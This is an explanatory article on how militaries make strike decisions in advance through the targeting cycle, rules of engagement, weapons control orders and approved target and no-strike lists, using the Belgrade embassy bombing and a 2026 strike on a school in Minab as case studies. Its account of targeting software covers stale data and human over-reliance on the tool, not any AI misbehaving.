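# Deciding in advance whom and what to attack: rules of engagement, approved target lists and kill boxes

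## How a strike is decided, and which decisions can be made in advance

Advance deliberation, or front-loading, means settling the moral and legal questions of an attack before the engagement begins, so that little remains to decide when someone fires. A commander may issue a rule about when troops can shoot, approve a list of buildings to attack, mark off a block of ground for bombing, or have technicians load a description of enemy tanks into a weapon. In each case the killing happens hours or much longer after the decision.

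Militaries decide in advance whom and what to attack mainly to save time. A mobile missile launcher can leave its hiding place, fire and drive off within minutes. Identifying it, estimating the harm to people nearby, getting a lawyer's opinion and reaching a commander with the authority to approve a strike can take hours, and for a complicated target days or more. For such fleeting targets, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, advises "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". How much can be decided in advance depends on what goes into a decision to strike.

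### The six phases of the targeting cycle

Military targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs divide it into six phases, though staffs run some at the same time and go back to earlier ones when the situation changes.

In phase 1 the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services taking part in a campaign, sets objectives and issues guidance. The guidance includes the criteria for identifying targets, the actions subordinates may take against them, the fleeting targets that take priority over everything else, and the names of those who may validate or approve targets on the commander's behalf. Naming these people is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate in advance an authority that the superior would otherwise exercise case by case. The commander has therefore passed some decisions down the chain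 of command before anyone picks a target.

Phase 2, target development, is one of the longest. Analysts study how an enemy system such as an air defence network fits together, pick out the parts whose loss would matter most, and build an electronic folder on each candidate target. Intelligence agencies may vet the riskier candidates to check that the folder is correct about what a place does. In target validation, a board then checks that each target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply. A separate no-strike list names hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

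Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, mostly to show how much happens in this phase. Analysing one target system can take many months. Planners would like to start in peacetime, but it is politically awkward for an alliance to study how to attack a country with which it has no quarrel. Forces that skip the work may run out of prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war and then react to whatever appears. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Ekelhof concludes that critics of these weapons look for the selection of targets at the moment of firing, although much of it has happened long before.

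In phase 3 staff match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs treat this estimate as only one factor in the decision. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase 4 the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and units receive their orders. In phase 5 a unit plans its own mission and carries it out. In phase 6 analysts assess whether the attack worked, and their findings shape the next round.

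Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence that soldiers call find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors pick up something of interest. Crews fix its position and obtain positive identification, the required level of certainty that it is a lawful target. They keep it in view while a commander or a delegate confirms that it is a valid target, chooses a weapon and approves the attack. Then the unit strikes and somebody checks the result. If the target was already in the plan, people use these steps mostly to confirm earlier decisions, though they may change or cancel them, but if it wasn't, they have to make the decisions on the spot.

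### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Military doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, for which staff either schedule a strike or hold one ready until the target appears. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually the present 24-hour period. Some of these are already on a list, but nobody expected a chance to attack them that day. Staff did not anticipate the others at all. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but accept that there may be less detail on a target found at short notice.

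The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by the time available for planning, not by whether the target can move. Staff can plan an attack on a mobile target if they have time to include it in the order that assigns missions to aircraft, and a late change of plan can move a fixed building into the dynamic process.

On-call targets are the interesting case for advance deliberation. Staff plan the action deliberately but set no time for it, and a crew normally carries it out dynamically. The commander might expect to find a launcher, for example, without knowing when or, often, where. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) distinguishes between a commander approving enemy vehicle X at location Y as a target and approving enemy vehicles of a certain type. Someone (or some sensor) must later judge whether the thing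 in view fits the type, because the commander has approved a description rather than relying on facts about a particular vehicle.

### The legal questions, and why the answers expire

Every attack has to satisfy rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined it, but *When Intelligence Fails*, a 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, notes that its core provisions on attack are widely recognised as customary law.

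Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. Attackers may aim at combatants who have not surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

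Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical limit, so someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage, even though they are different kinds of things.

The duty of precautions in Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as they can, and to call off the attack if the target proves unlawful. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A drone crew with ten minutes must make the checks it can in that time, while a staff with a month to study a fixed building must do much more. Making more of the decisions in advance therefore also raises the standard of care an attack's planners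 must meet.

The test for military objectives applies "in the circumstances ruling at the time", a qualification that matters more than any other for decisions made in advance. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a school that enemy troops have occupied. While the troops are inside, the school is a military objective, provided that attacking it offers a definite advantage. If they leave, it may stop being one, even though the building hasn't changed. A correct finding that a building is a lawful target can therefore become wrong within days.

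Target data can also stay wrong for ten years. On 28 February 2026 missiles struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people. According to press accounts of a preliminary US military inquiry, the target data still classed the building as part of the neighbouring naval base, although it had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The classification may well have been accurate when an analyst first entered it. Just Security argues that the treaty wording calls for an assessment at the time of the attack, and that "everything feasible" must at least include using reasonably current data.

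Answers about proportionality go out of date even faster. A street that is empty at night fills up in the morning, which raises the expected harm to civilians. The military advantage changes too. A bridge that a land commander wants destroyed at a particular hour, to trap an enemy column, is worth less once the column has crossed.

Armed forces make some strike decisions in advance and reuse them, in four main forms. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. An approved target list contains places, objects or people that a commander has already cleared for attack under stated conditions. A kill box is a defined block of ground and airspace in which crews can fire with little or no further coordination with friendly forces. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes an autonomous weapon apply force.

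### One launcher, two timelines

A hypothetical case shows how these measures help. A mobile missile launcher hidden in a shed drives to a firing point beside a road, where it will stay in the open for 25 minutes. A drone crew sees it at the start of those 25 minutes.

In one version, nobody has prepared anything. In the other, staff validated this type of launcher as a target the day before and listed six likely firing points. For each point, they chose a weapon and estimated the harm to anyone in the surrounding houses. A lawyer reviewed the plan, and the commander authorized the duty officer to approve a strike if the drone crew identifies the launcher and reports the houses empty. The times below, in minutes, are illustrative and don't come from a real operation.

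| Question or step | All asked on sighting | Most answered the day before | What is left to do on sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a launcher of this type a military objective, and worth attacking? | 5 | 0 | Nothing, unless the situation has changed |
| Is this vehicle such a launcher, and where exactly is it? | 4 | 4 | All of it |
| Which weapon should the force use? | 8 | 1 | Confirm that the chosen weapon is available |
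| Whom would it harm nearby, and would that be excessive? | 12 | 3 | Look at who is there now |
| Does the lawyer see a problem? | 8 | 1 | Check that the facts fit the reviewed plan |
| Are friendly aircraft and troops clear? | 6 | 1 | Confirm their positions |
| Who can approve, and do they? | 10 | 1 | The duty officer decides |
| Has anything changed before release? | 1 | 1 | All of it |
| The weapon flies to the target | 6 | 6 | All of it |
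| Total minutes | 60 | 18 | |

With preparation, the weapon arrives seven minutes before the launcher leaves, rather than 35 minutes after. A real staff would work on several steps at once, which would narrow the gap, but an unprepared staff would still have to find the commander and brief the lawyer from scratch.

Most of the remaining minutes go to establishing facts that did not exist the day before, such as whether the vehicle on this road is a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck, and who is standing beside it. A target that nobody has yet located obviously cannot be identified in advance, but allies have not entirely agreed on whether a planned target can be. The Joint Chiefs place positive identification in the fix step, during execution. When NATO issued its targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy entered a reservation that only dynamic targeting always requires identification to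 wait for the execution phase. That seems to leave room for identifying a planned target earlier. NATO replaced that edition with a new *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

When assessing proportionality, staff can judge in advance how much destroying a launcher is worth, but they can judge the harm only on a condition, here that the houses are empty. They therefore approve the strike on that condition, and the duty officer has to check whether it holds. This is much quicker than weighing lives against advantage from the beginning, but it covers only the risks the staff anticipated. Suppose the houses are empty, but forty people are queuing at a water truck by the road. An officer who reads the condition literally will approve the strike, while one who notices the queue has to reconsider the whole question of proportionality, with little time and perhaps no lawyer available.

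The people who plan a strike the day before have time to think but know little about the case that will actually arise, while the duty officer can see the case but has hardly any time. One experienced targeting professional told Ekelhof that more time had not always brought greater success, though nearly any planner would want it.

Commanders also decide in advance how much risk to accept, a moral judgement that then applies to every later sighting. The Joint Chiefs note that in a major war a commander may accept more danger to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly, whereas in a limited operation the same danger may warrant slower coordination.

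Roorda argues that humans control an attack through the decision to pass what he calls the point of no return, after which no human can influence the attack's direct violent effects. For a sniper, that point is the pull of the trigger, while for a weapon programmed to search an area for enemy tanks, it is the launch, before the weapon has detected any tank. Whoever makes that decision must consider, among other things, how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect. Roorda holds that a person who does this properly has kept control. Others doubt it, and their disagreement is part of the debate over meaningful human control, the standard for how far humans must govern a weapon's use of force.

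Suppose the strike goes ahead and kills the people in the queue. The commander set the condition, the lawyer reviewed it, the duty officer found that it was met, and the crew fired at the target they were ordered to hit. On Minab, Just Security says that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to verify, and it describes the failure as systemic rather than individual. Every device for deciding early therefore leaves open whether people still control the killing when it happens, and which of them is accountable for the result.

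## Rules of engagement and weapons control orders

Rules of engagement matter most when a target is not on an approved list. A sailor who sees a speedboat turn towards the ship, or a soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car that hasn't slowed down, has no time to consult a lawyer, so their superiors decide beforehand how they may respond. The rules also cover actions short of killing, such as firing warning shots, boarding ships, detaining people and crossing borders.

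Governments usually classify the rules for real operations, but the US standing rules of June 2005 are partly public. The Department of Defense (2023) released them after a freedom of information request, with many passages blanked out. They govern US forces abroad, and commanders add further rules for particular missions. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, still used them as its basic text. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a complete menu of specimen rules that any country can use. Its four drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States.

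### Writing, approving and passing down a rule

To draft rules of engagement, staff list the mission's tasks from the operation order and look for any that the rules already in force don't allow. They then choose rules from the Sanremo menu, which groups them in numbered series, each covering one activity. Series 23, for example, deals with warning shots outside self-defence. Rule 23A prohibits them, 23C allows them in order to make someone comply with particular instructions, and 23D allows them without that condition. Many rules contain a blank marked "SPECIFY", where the drafters write in an area, a weapon or a group of people. Every set must include a rule on self-defence and one on carrying weapons, even if the rule chosen is a prohibition.

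Operations officers lead this work and lawyers assist them, in both the US system and the Sanremo model. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* says lawyers should learn what weapons and units can do, and operators should learn the legal limits on force. Both kinds of knowledge are needed because a rule has to be legally exact and also clear enough for a gunner to apply in the dark.

Approval then travels by formatted message. Cole and colleagues give the example of an invented naval force enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass the force, and smugglers shelter in Bravo's territorial waters. The commander requests two new rules, one allowing force, up to deadly force, against anyone forcibly interfering with the mission, and another allowing entry into Bravo's waters. A superior grants the first and refuses the second because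 the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomatic action. The main argument for leaving some decisions to superiors is that the captain who wanted to chase smugglers had no way of weighing that diplomacy.

Each message repeats every rule still in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. The repetition guards against mistakes like the one in the specimen, where the superior approves rule 20C, which was already in force, in the opening paragraph, but approves 20D, the rule the commander had requested, in the paragraph below.

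Few soldiers read the full rules of engagement. Instead, they get a pocket card. The Sanremo handbook's model card for armed conflict has nine short points. It tells soldiers to give a warning before firing in self-defence if there is time, and separately lists the forces and objects they may attack within a stated area. US planners also consider special instructions for aircrews and translations for allies. Whoever shortens the rules has to decide which qualifications to drop, and the handbook warns that cards are no substitute for training.

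Drafters must also decide whether commanders may take measures that the rules don't mention. The US standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the approval. Cole and colleagues instead have commanders assume that, beyond self-defence, they have no authority for a measure the rules don't mention. In the same unforeseen situation, a ship under the US rules could therefore act at once while a ship under the restrictive rules asked permission. A restrictive default suits a government that fears unplanned violence more than delay. The Department of Defense uses one inside the United States, where troops need the Secretary of Defense's approval for weapons and tactics that the domestic rules don't list.

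### Conduct, intent and declared hostile forces

Under the US rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property the government has designated for protection. It includes force used directly to obstruct the mission. Hostile intent is a threat to use such force imminently. Either one gives a unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit, although the commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

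Most of the difficulty is in the word "imminent", which in the US text "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent from the facts they know at the time. A sentry can therefore fire before an attack begins, but the definition doesn't specify how long before.

To identify hostile intent, Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention. Their examples of possible hostile intent include aiming weapons, closing to within firing range, flying an attack profile and passing targeting information to others. They say no checklist can settle whether intent is hostile, and the US drafters agree. If time allows, troops should test the other side's intentions by calling out, signalling, changing course to see whether they are followed, or firing a warning shot. Failure to respond may count as evidence of hostile intent,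 so a driver who is deaf or doesn't understand the language could be mistaken for a threat.

The handbook lists pointing a radar at a ship or aircraft as a possible sign of hostile intent, but it also suggests switching on a fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons, to test someone else's intent. Two nervous crews following this guidance could each mistake the other's test for the start of an attack.

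When acting in self-defence, troops should give a warning and a chance to withdraw when circumstances permit, and use no more force than they need to end the threat decisively. They may pursue an attacker who still poses a threat. Proportionality in self-defence concerns how the force used compares with the threat, and is separate from the rule of the same name on incidental harm to civilians.

In *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?*, Corn argues that the self-defence provisions in the American standing rules rest on a mistaken foundation. He treats service members as agents of the state rather than independent actors. A soldier firing under a personal right of self-defence looks the same from outside as one firing on authority lent by the government, but the distinction matters in practice because the government can clearly set conditions on the authority it lends.

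Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US troops may attack anyone they identify as a member, without having to judge that person's conduct or wait for a threat. They may attack an enemy soldier asleep in a truck, for example, even though he shows no hostile intent. The definition of a hostile force covers civilian and paramilitary groups and terrorists as well as armies. In the released copy, the government has withheld the paragraph on who may make the declaration.

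All the remaining doubt is then about identification, and the Sanremo menu lets commanders decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Rule 31A requires visual identification, with binoculars allowed. Rule 31C lets drafters require a certain number or combination of thirteen listed means, including thermal imaging, intercepted signals, flight path and a reply to an electronic query. Requiring two means instead of one makes identification somewhat more certain but somewhat slower in every later engagement.

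Declaring a force hostile saves the most work when the enemy wears uniform. The specimen rule on declared hostile forces also covers civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, who cannot be recognised by their clothes, so troops have to look at what each person is doing. This brings back much of the judgement that the declaration was meant to remove. Even in a uniformed army, the law protects medical staff and chaplains, and a crew still has to judge whether a man in view has just dropped his rifle to surrender.

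### Who holds the authority

The US standing rules number their additional measures by the level of authority that controls them. The Secretary of Defense must approve measures 001 to 099. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run US operations in a region or a function such as transport, can approve measures 100 to 199 unless the Secretary withholds them. Subordinate commanders can use most measures numbered 200 and above unless someone higher up objects.

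Pre-delegation happens largely during planning. The Department of Defense tells staff, as they play through each possible course of action, to look for powers that subordinates will need but a higher headquarters normally keeps, and for the rules subordinates will need at decisive moments. If staff find a missing power in advance, a commander can request it while there is still time to argue about it. In the launcher example, reaching someone who could approve the strike took ten minutes of a 25-minute opportunity.

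Cole and colleagues offer a halfway arrangement called a retained rule, which higher authority approves but no one can use until a named commander activates it. In the sanctions example, the operation's commander keeps control of disabling fire (shots meant to stop a ship rather than sink it), and the multinational commander above keeps control of boarding uncooperative ships. A commander may release a retained rule for one case, or for a period, an area or a mission. Releasing it for a fixed period lets subordinates act quickly and forces someone to review the facts when the period ends.

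Commanders may tighten the rules their superiors set but may never loosen them. Under the US rules, commanders who restrict rules approved by the Secretary must report the restriction to the Secretary as soon as practicable, so that the Secretary learns of excessive caution as well as excessive force. In coalitions, each country may also keep its own limits. A sample chart for four navies shows two that may fire warning shots freely, one that needs permission from higher authority, and one that may not fire them at all, so the treatment of a suspect ship depends partly on which navy's patrol it meets.

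Decisions made at a high level of command can draw on wider political and intelligence knowledge, but they take longer, and air defence often has very little time. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander sets conditions and limits based on the threat and the complexity of the engagements, and other control centres act within them. One tool is weapons control status, the standing order that sets how sure a crew must be before it fires. Commanders may delegate authority over this status down to the tactical level.

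### One unidentified aircraft under three orders

Suppose a missile crew detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying towards them at 600 kilometres an hour. The aircraft will be overhead in six minutes. The crew sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, and gets no reply. Cloud hides the aircraft. It might be an enemy bomber, a friendly one with a broken transponder, or an airliner far off its route.

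Under weapons free, a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. The missing reply leaves this one unidentified, so the crew may fire at once. Under weapons tight, a crew may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. A missing reply doesn't prove hostility, so the crew must keep tracking and look for better evidence, such as the aircraft's point of origin or the signals from its radar. Under weapons hold, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order.

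| What the crew has established | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is friendly | Do not fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Nothing: no identification and no sign of attack | May fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| It is hostile but is flying past | May fire | May fire | Do not fire without an order |
| It is hostile and attacking the battery | May fire | May fire | May fire in self-defence |

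The crew has the same radar and the same evidence in all three cases, but a commander has already decided, perhaps the previous evening, who bears the risk when an aircraft can't be identified. Under weapons free, the pilot has to show that the aircraft is friendly, and a friendly pilot with a faulty transponder may be killed. Under weapons tight, the crew has to establish that the aircraft is hostile before firing, so if an unidentified aircraft turns out to be a bomber, the people beneath it may be killed.

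In a hypothetical case, 100 aircraft approach over several days, 80 of them friendly and 20 hostile. The crew identifies 90 per cent of the friendly aircraft and 75 per cent of the hostile ones, and never mistakes one side for the other. That leaves 8 friendly and 5 hostile aircraft unidentified. If every shot hits, changing the order from tight to free would destroy 5 more hostile aircraft, but also 8 friendly ones. The change would be worth making only if letting a hostile aircraft through were more than 1.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly one.

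If the mix is reversed, with 20 friendly aircraft and 80 hostile ones, the same crew and equipment leave 22 unidentified, of which 20 are hostile. Firing on them under weapons free would destroy 2 friendly aircraft and 20 hostile ones. In general, weapons free does better when the number of unidentified enemies times the harm each would do exceeds the number of unidentified friends times the harm from losing each one.

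A weapons control order depends on an estimate of who is in the sky, and that estimate can become wrong without anyone at the battery noticing. If the air force starts bringing its own damaged bombers home along a route the battery covers, a battery following an order that was reasonable yesterday will kill friendly crews until someone changes the order. An officer at headquarters is most likely to know about the new route, which is a reason to keep the decision there, although an officer at the battery is most likely to see an attack developing.

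This scheme doesn't suit airliners, which belong to neither air force. Taken literally, weapons free would let a crew shoot one down for not being identified as friendly. Other rules restrict this, including the duty to take feasible precautions. Before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, US forces have to consider whether it is civilian, in distress, lost, hijacked or carrying a defector. They must try to identify an unknown aircraft in defended airspace by any means available, and when feasible send an interceptor to look at it, taking care not to startle the people on board. Six minutes may be enough for a radio call and a check of flight plans, but it is seldom enough to get an interceptor there unless one is already nearby.

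Even under weapons hold, a crew can fire if it judges that an aircraft has hostile intent, so the order isn't an absolute safeguard. A steep descent towards the battery may be a bombing run or an approach to an airfield just behind it. In such cases, weapons hold depends on the same uncertain judgement as the rest of the rules of engagement.

### When a precise rule helps

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because officials decide what counts as too fast before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because someone has to work out what it means in each case. Most sets of rules of engagement mix rules, such as "identify the target visually before firing", with standards, such as "hostile intent".

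A precise rule takes longer to write than a standard but is quicker to apply. Suppose it takes *D* more hours to write and saves *s* hours each time someone uses it. In a share *e* of cases, the facts don't fit and the rule gives the wrong answer, each time doing harm equivalent to *m* hours. Over *n* cases, the rule is worth writing if *n* × (*s* − *e* × *m*) is greater than *D*. Hours and lives don't really share a unit, but the expression shows that frequent use justifies the effort of drafting only if the cases are alike. When they vary so much that *e* × *m* exceeds *s*, using the rule more often does more harm.

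A checkpoint shows the benefits and dangers of fixed rules. Hundreds of cars arrive each day, and nearly all of them stop. Signs, barriers and a fixed sequence of warnings help the guards act consistently and tell drivers what to expect. If the commander adds that guards must fire at any car that passes the last barrier, they will stop a suicide bomber sooner than if they had to judge the driver's intent, but they will also kill a family whose brakes have failed. A guard applying a standard instead might notice the driver waving and pumping the brake pedal, but a young, frightened guard might misjudge what the driver is doing.

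Rules also change the pattern of mistakes. Guards who each judge hostile intent for themselves will make scattered errors, some firing too quickly and some too slowly, while a bad rule leads every checkpoint to make the same error on the same day. A uniform error can be worse in the short run, but it is easier to detect and correct, provided that reports reach someone who can change the rule. Cole and colleagues want commanders to review rules continually and to ask for clarification at once if the rules are unclear. The US drafters give commanders two aims that are in tension: guidance clear enough to avoid hesitation, and as much flexibility as possible. They describe the rules as a tool that can never replace a commander's judgement.

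Armed forces therefore often combine rules and standards. The Sanremo list of hostile-intent indicators gives guards concrete things to look for but leaves them to judge whether someone has hostile intent. A commander can also use a rule to prohibit and a standard to permit, for instance by banning all unobserved artillery fire into towns while leaving observed fire to judgement. The ban has little downside because unobserved fire into a town is rarely right.

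### What permission can't do

None of these documents can make an unlawful attack lawful. Cole and colleagues write that rules of engagement may restrict targeting more than the law of war requires but must never permit what it forbids. Governments often have reasons to restrict attacks that the law allows, such as keeping an ally, avoiding a wider war or preserving a bridge that their own troops will need. A commander might prohibit any attack in which planners foresee harm to civilians, or order troops only to disable a power station that they could lawfully destroy.

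The handbook's model targeting checklist separates authority to attack from the legality of the attack. The attacker first checks for authority under the rules of engagement or other orders, and goes no further without it. An attacker who has authority must still work through the legal tests of distinction, proportionality and precautions, any of which the strike could fail.

People are most likely to confuse permission with lawfulness when the rules set a numerical limit on civilian deaths. Suppose a commander lets majors approve strikes expected to kill no more than five civilians. A strike expected to kill two civilians to destroy a single parked motorcycle is within the limit but may well be unlawful, because the military advantage is so small. A strike expected to kill seven but stop an attack on a crowded town could be lawful, though the major would have to refer it to a superior. The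 limit determines only who may approve a strike, and that person must still weigh the expected harm against the advantage each time. An officer approving dozens of strikes a day could easily start to assume that five civilian deaths are acceptable in any strike.

It is hard to measure how such a limit affects civilians, because commanders may loosen their rules at the same time as they step up the fighting. Suppose a force raises its limit, and over the next year its strikes increase from 200 to 600 and civilian deaths rise from 40 to 180. Deaths are 4.5 times as high because strikes tripled and deaths per strike rose by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. The new rule may have contributed to the rise in deaths per strike, and also to the rise in strikes, because lower-ranking officers with authority to approve attacks will probably approve more of them.

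## Approved target lists and how their entries go out of date

A major authorized to approve strikes expected to kill no more than five civilians usually chooses targets from an approved list, on which analysts have recorded what each place is. The forecast of civilian deaths depends on that record. If analysts have recorded a primary school as a barracks, the forecast will be low and the limit on civilian deaths won't prevent the strike.

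### From nomination to the strike list

Suppose an analyst notices naval crews using a walled compound near a harbour and nominates it as a possible target. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US database of potential targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" identifier, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. At first the entry holds little besides the identifier, the coordinates and a label such as "naval barracks".

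During target development, analysts compile a folder that outlines the buildings, describes who works there and identifies the points a weapon should hit. Once the folder has passed vetting, legal review and validation, the target goes on the joint target list, where it may stay for years. When an operation approaches, staff select and rank targets from that list and give the commander a shorter strike list to approve. A crew launching cruise missiles from a ship hundreds of kilometres away never sees the target.

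Each reviewer who approves a target answers a different question and mostly relies on the earlier answers. A lawyer who reads that a building is a barracks may apply the law on barracks correctly without finding out that the sailors left in the spring.

A long chain of review adds little protection when every reviewer relies on the same information. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation into the Minab strike, names six groups who traditionally handle a target: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. If each group examined the place independently and had an even chance of noticing a wrong label, one wrong entry in 64 would get past all six. But if they all read the same folder and nothing in it hints at the mistake, they will miss every wrong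 entry, and adding more reviewers of that folder won't help.

### The same device used to forbid

Staff build a no-strike list in much the same way. They record a hospital's coordinates, its function and the date of their information, and planners later compare each proposed target with the list. This also saves time, because a planner who finds a match can stop without reconsidering whether the law protects hospitals. If soldiers have since taken over the building, someone with the authority can remove the entry or move it to the restricted list with conditions attached.

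A planner who finds no match on a list of protected sites learns much less than one who finds a match. The place may be a legitimate target, or it may be a protected site that nobody recorded or that is listed at an old address. The law protects a school whether or not anyone has listed it, and Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a school is not serving a military purpose.

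On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The following month, Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, told the Chinese government that intelligence officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency but had put it at the wrong point on the map. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China rejected the explanation. If Pickering's account is right, the bombing required two separate errors, a misplaced target and an outdated record of a protected site that kept the first error from being caught.

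Target lists and no-strike lists also go wrong in different ways. Civilians may have moved into a building since it was put on a target list, so staff have to keep rechecking existing entries. An old entry on a no-strike list is less dangerous, since at worst it spares a building that soldiers now occupy. The greater danger is that the list omits somewhere like a clinic that opened last year, so staff have to keep searching for places they don't yet know about.

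Mistakenly attacking a protected place does much more harm than mistakenly sparing a military target, so it makes sense to require less evidence to protect a place than to attack it. An analyst's note that a building looks like a school could be enough to suspend its entry on the target list until someone checks again. An enemy might exploit this by painting a playground on the roof of a barracks, but that would protect the barracks only until the check was finished.

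### The school at Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stands beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, on land that was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Straight Arrow News reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. According to the Los Angeles Times, builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025 dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian outlet's version of a CNN report. Counting from 2017, the site had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years.

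Officials told Bloomberg that one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets.

Accounts of the following years conflict. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), citing press reports, wrote to the Pentagon on 13 July 2026 that staff had reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the signatories, wrote eleven days later that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". CNN's sources instead describe a record so old that it carried a warning to verify it again. A review in any of those years should have revealed the school if revalidating means looking at the site. The accounts are compatible if some reviewers only reread the folder, or if they studied new images but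 recorded their findings in another system, as the analyst had in 2019. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, a pace they probably couldn't have sustained without a list. Officials told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time for finalising targets. Analysts rushed to update records on thousands of sites but didn't finish. Aydogan (2026), citing CNN, reports that they started with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, and left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. Much of the information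 used for the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

Checking records in that order made sense for protecting American crews, since a missile battery that survives because of a bad record can fire back. It was close to the reverse of the order needed to protect civilians, because a fixed building with an old record may well have new occupants, such as a school, while a mobile launcher won't change use in that way. A planner concerned only with civilians would multiply the chance that a site's use had changed by the number of people likely to be inside if it had, and check the sites with the highest results first.

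The Pentagon's software attached warnings to the old records. According to Antena 3 CNN, a senior officer had to approve each flagged site before staff could add it to the target list. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency". The senators found this hard to excuse because the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

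Even a careful officer would have struggled with these warnings. If many records were ten years old, the software must have flagged many sites, most of them probably still military. The age of a record does not show which of the flagged buildings now has children in it. The officer could order a fresh look at all of them, drop them all or accept them all, and only accepting them all would have produced the required number of targets on time.

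Much of the list-building ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets commanders manage an operation from targeting onwards. Staff entered the school site, still classed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

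Those officials also said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the company wasn't responsible for the accuracy of the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to rely on understandings that differ from the contract. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the feature has already caught some anomalies, which suggests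 that a similar check might have been possible before the war.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that whether an AI system mistook a school for a base is too narrow a question. In their view, AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into operations faster, with fewer opportunities to verify it. The dates support the claim that the error may not have come from AI, since the record was already wrong by about 2017 and an analyst had seen the problem by 2019. Whether faster targeting reduces verification depends on how commanders use the time saved. Staff who finish a list in minutes could spend the rest of the day studying recent pictures of the listed sites, but in February the demand was for more targets.

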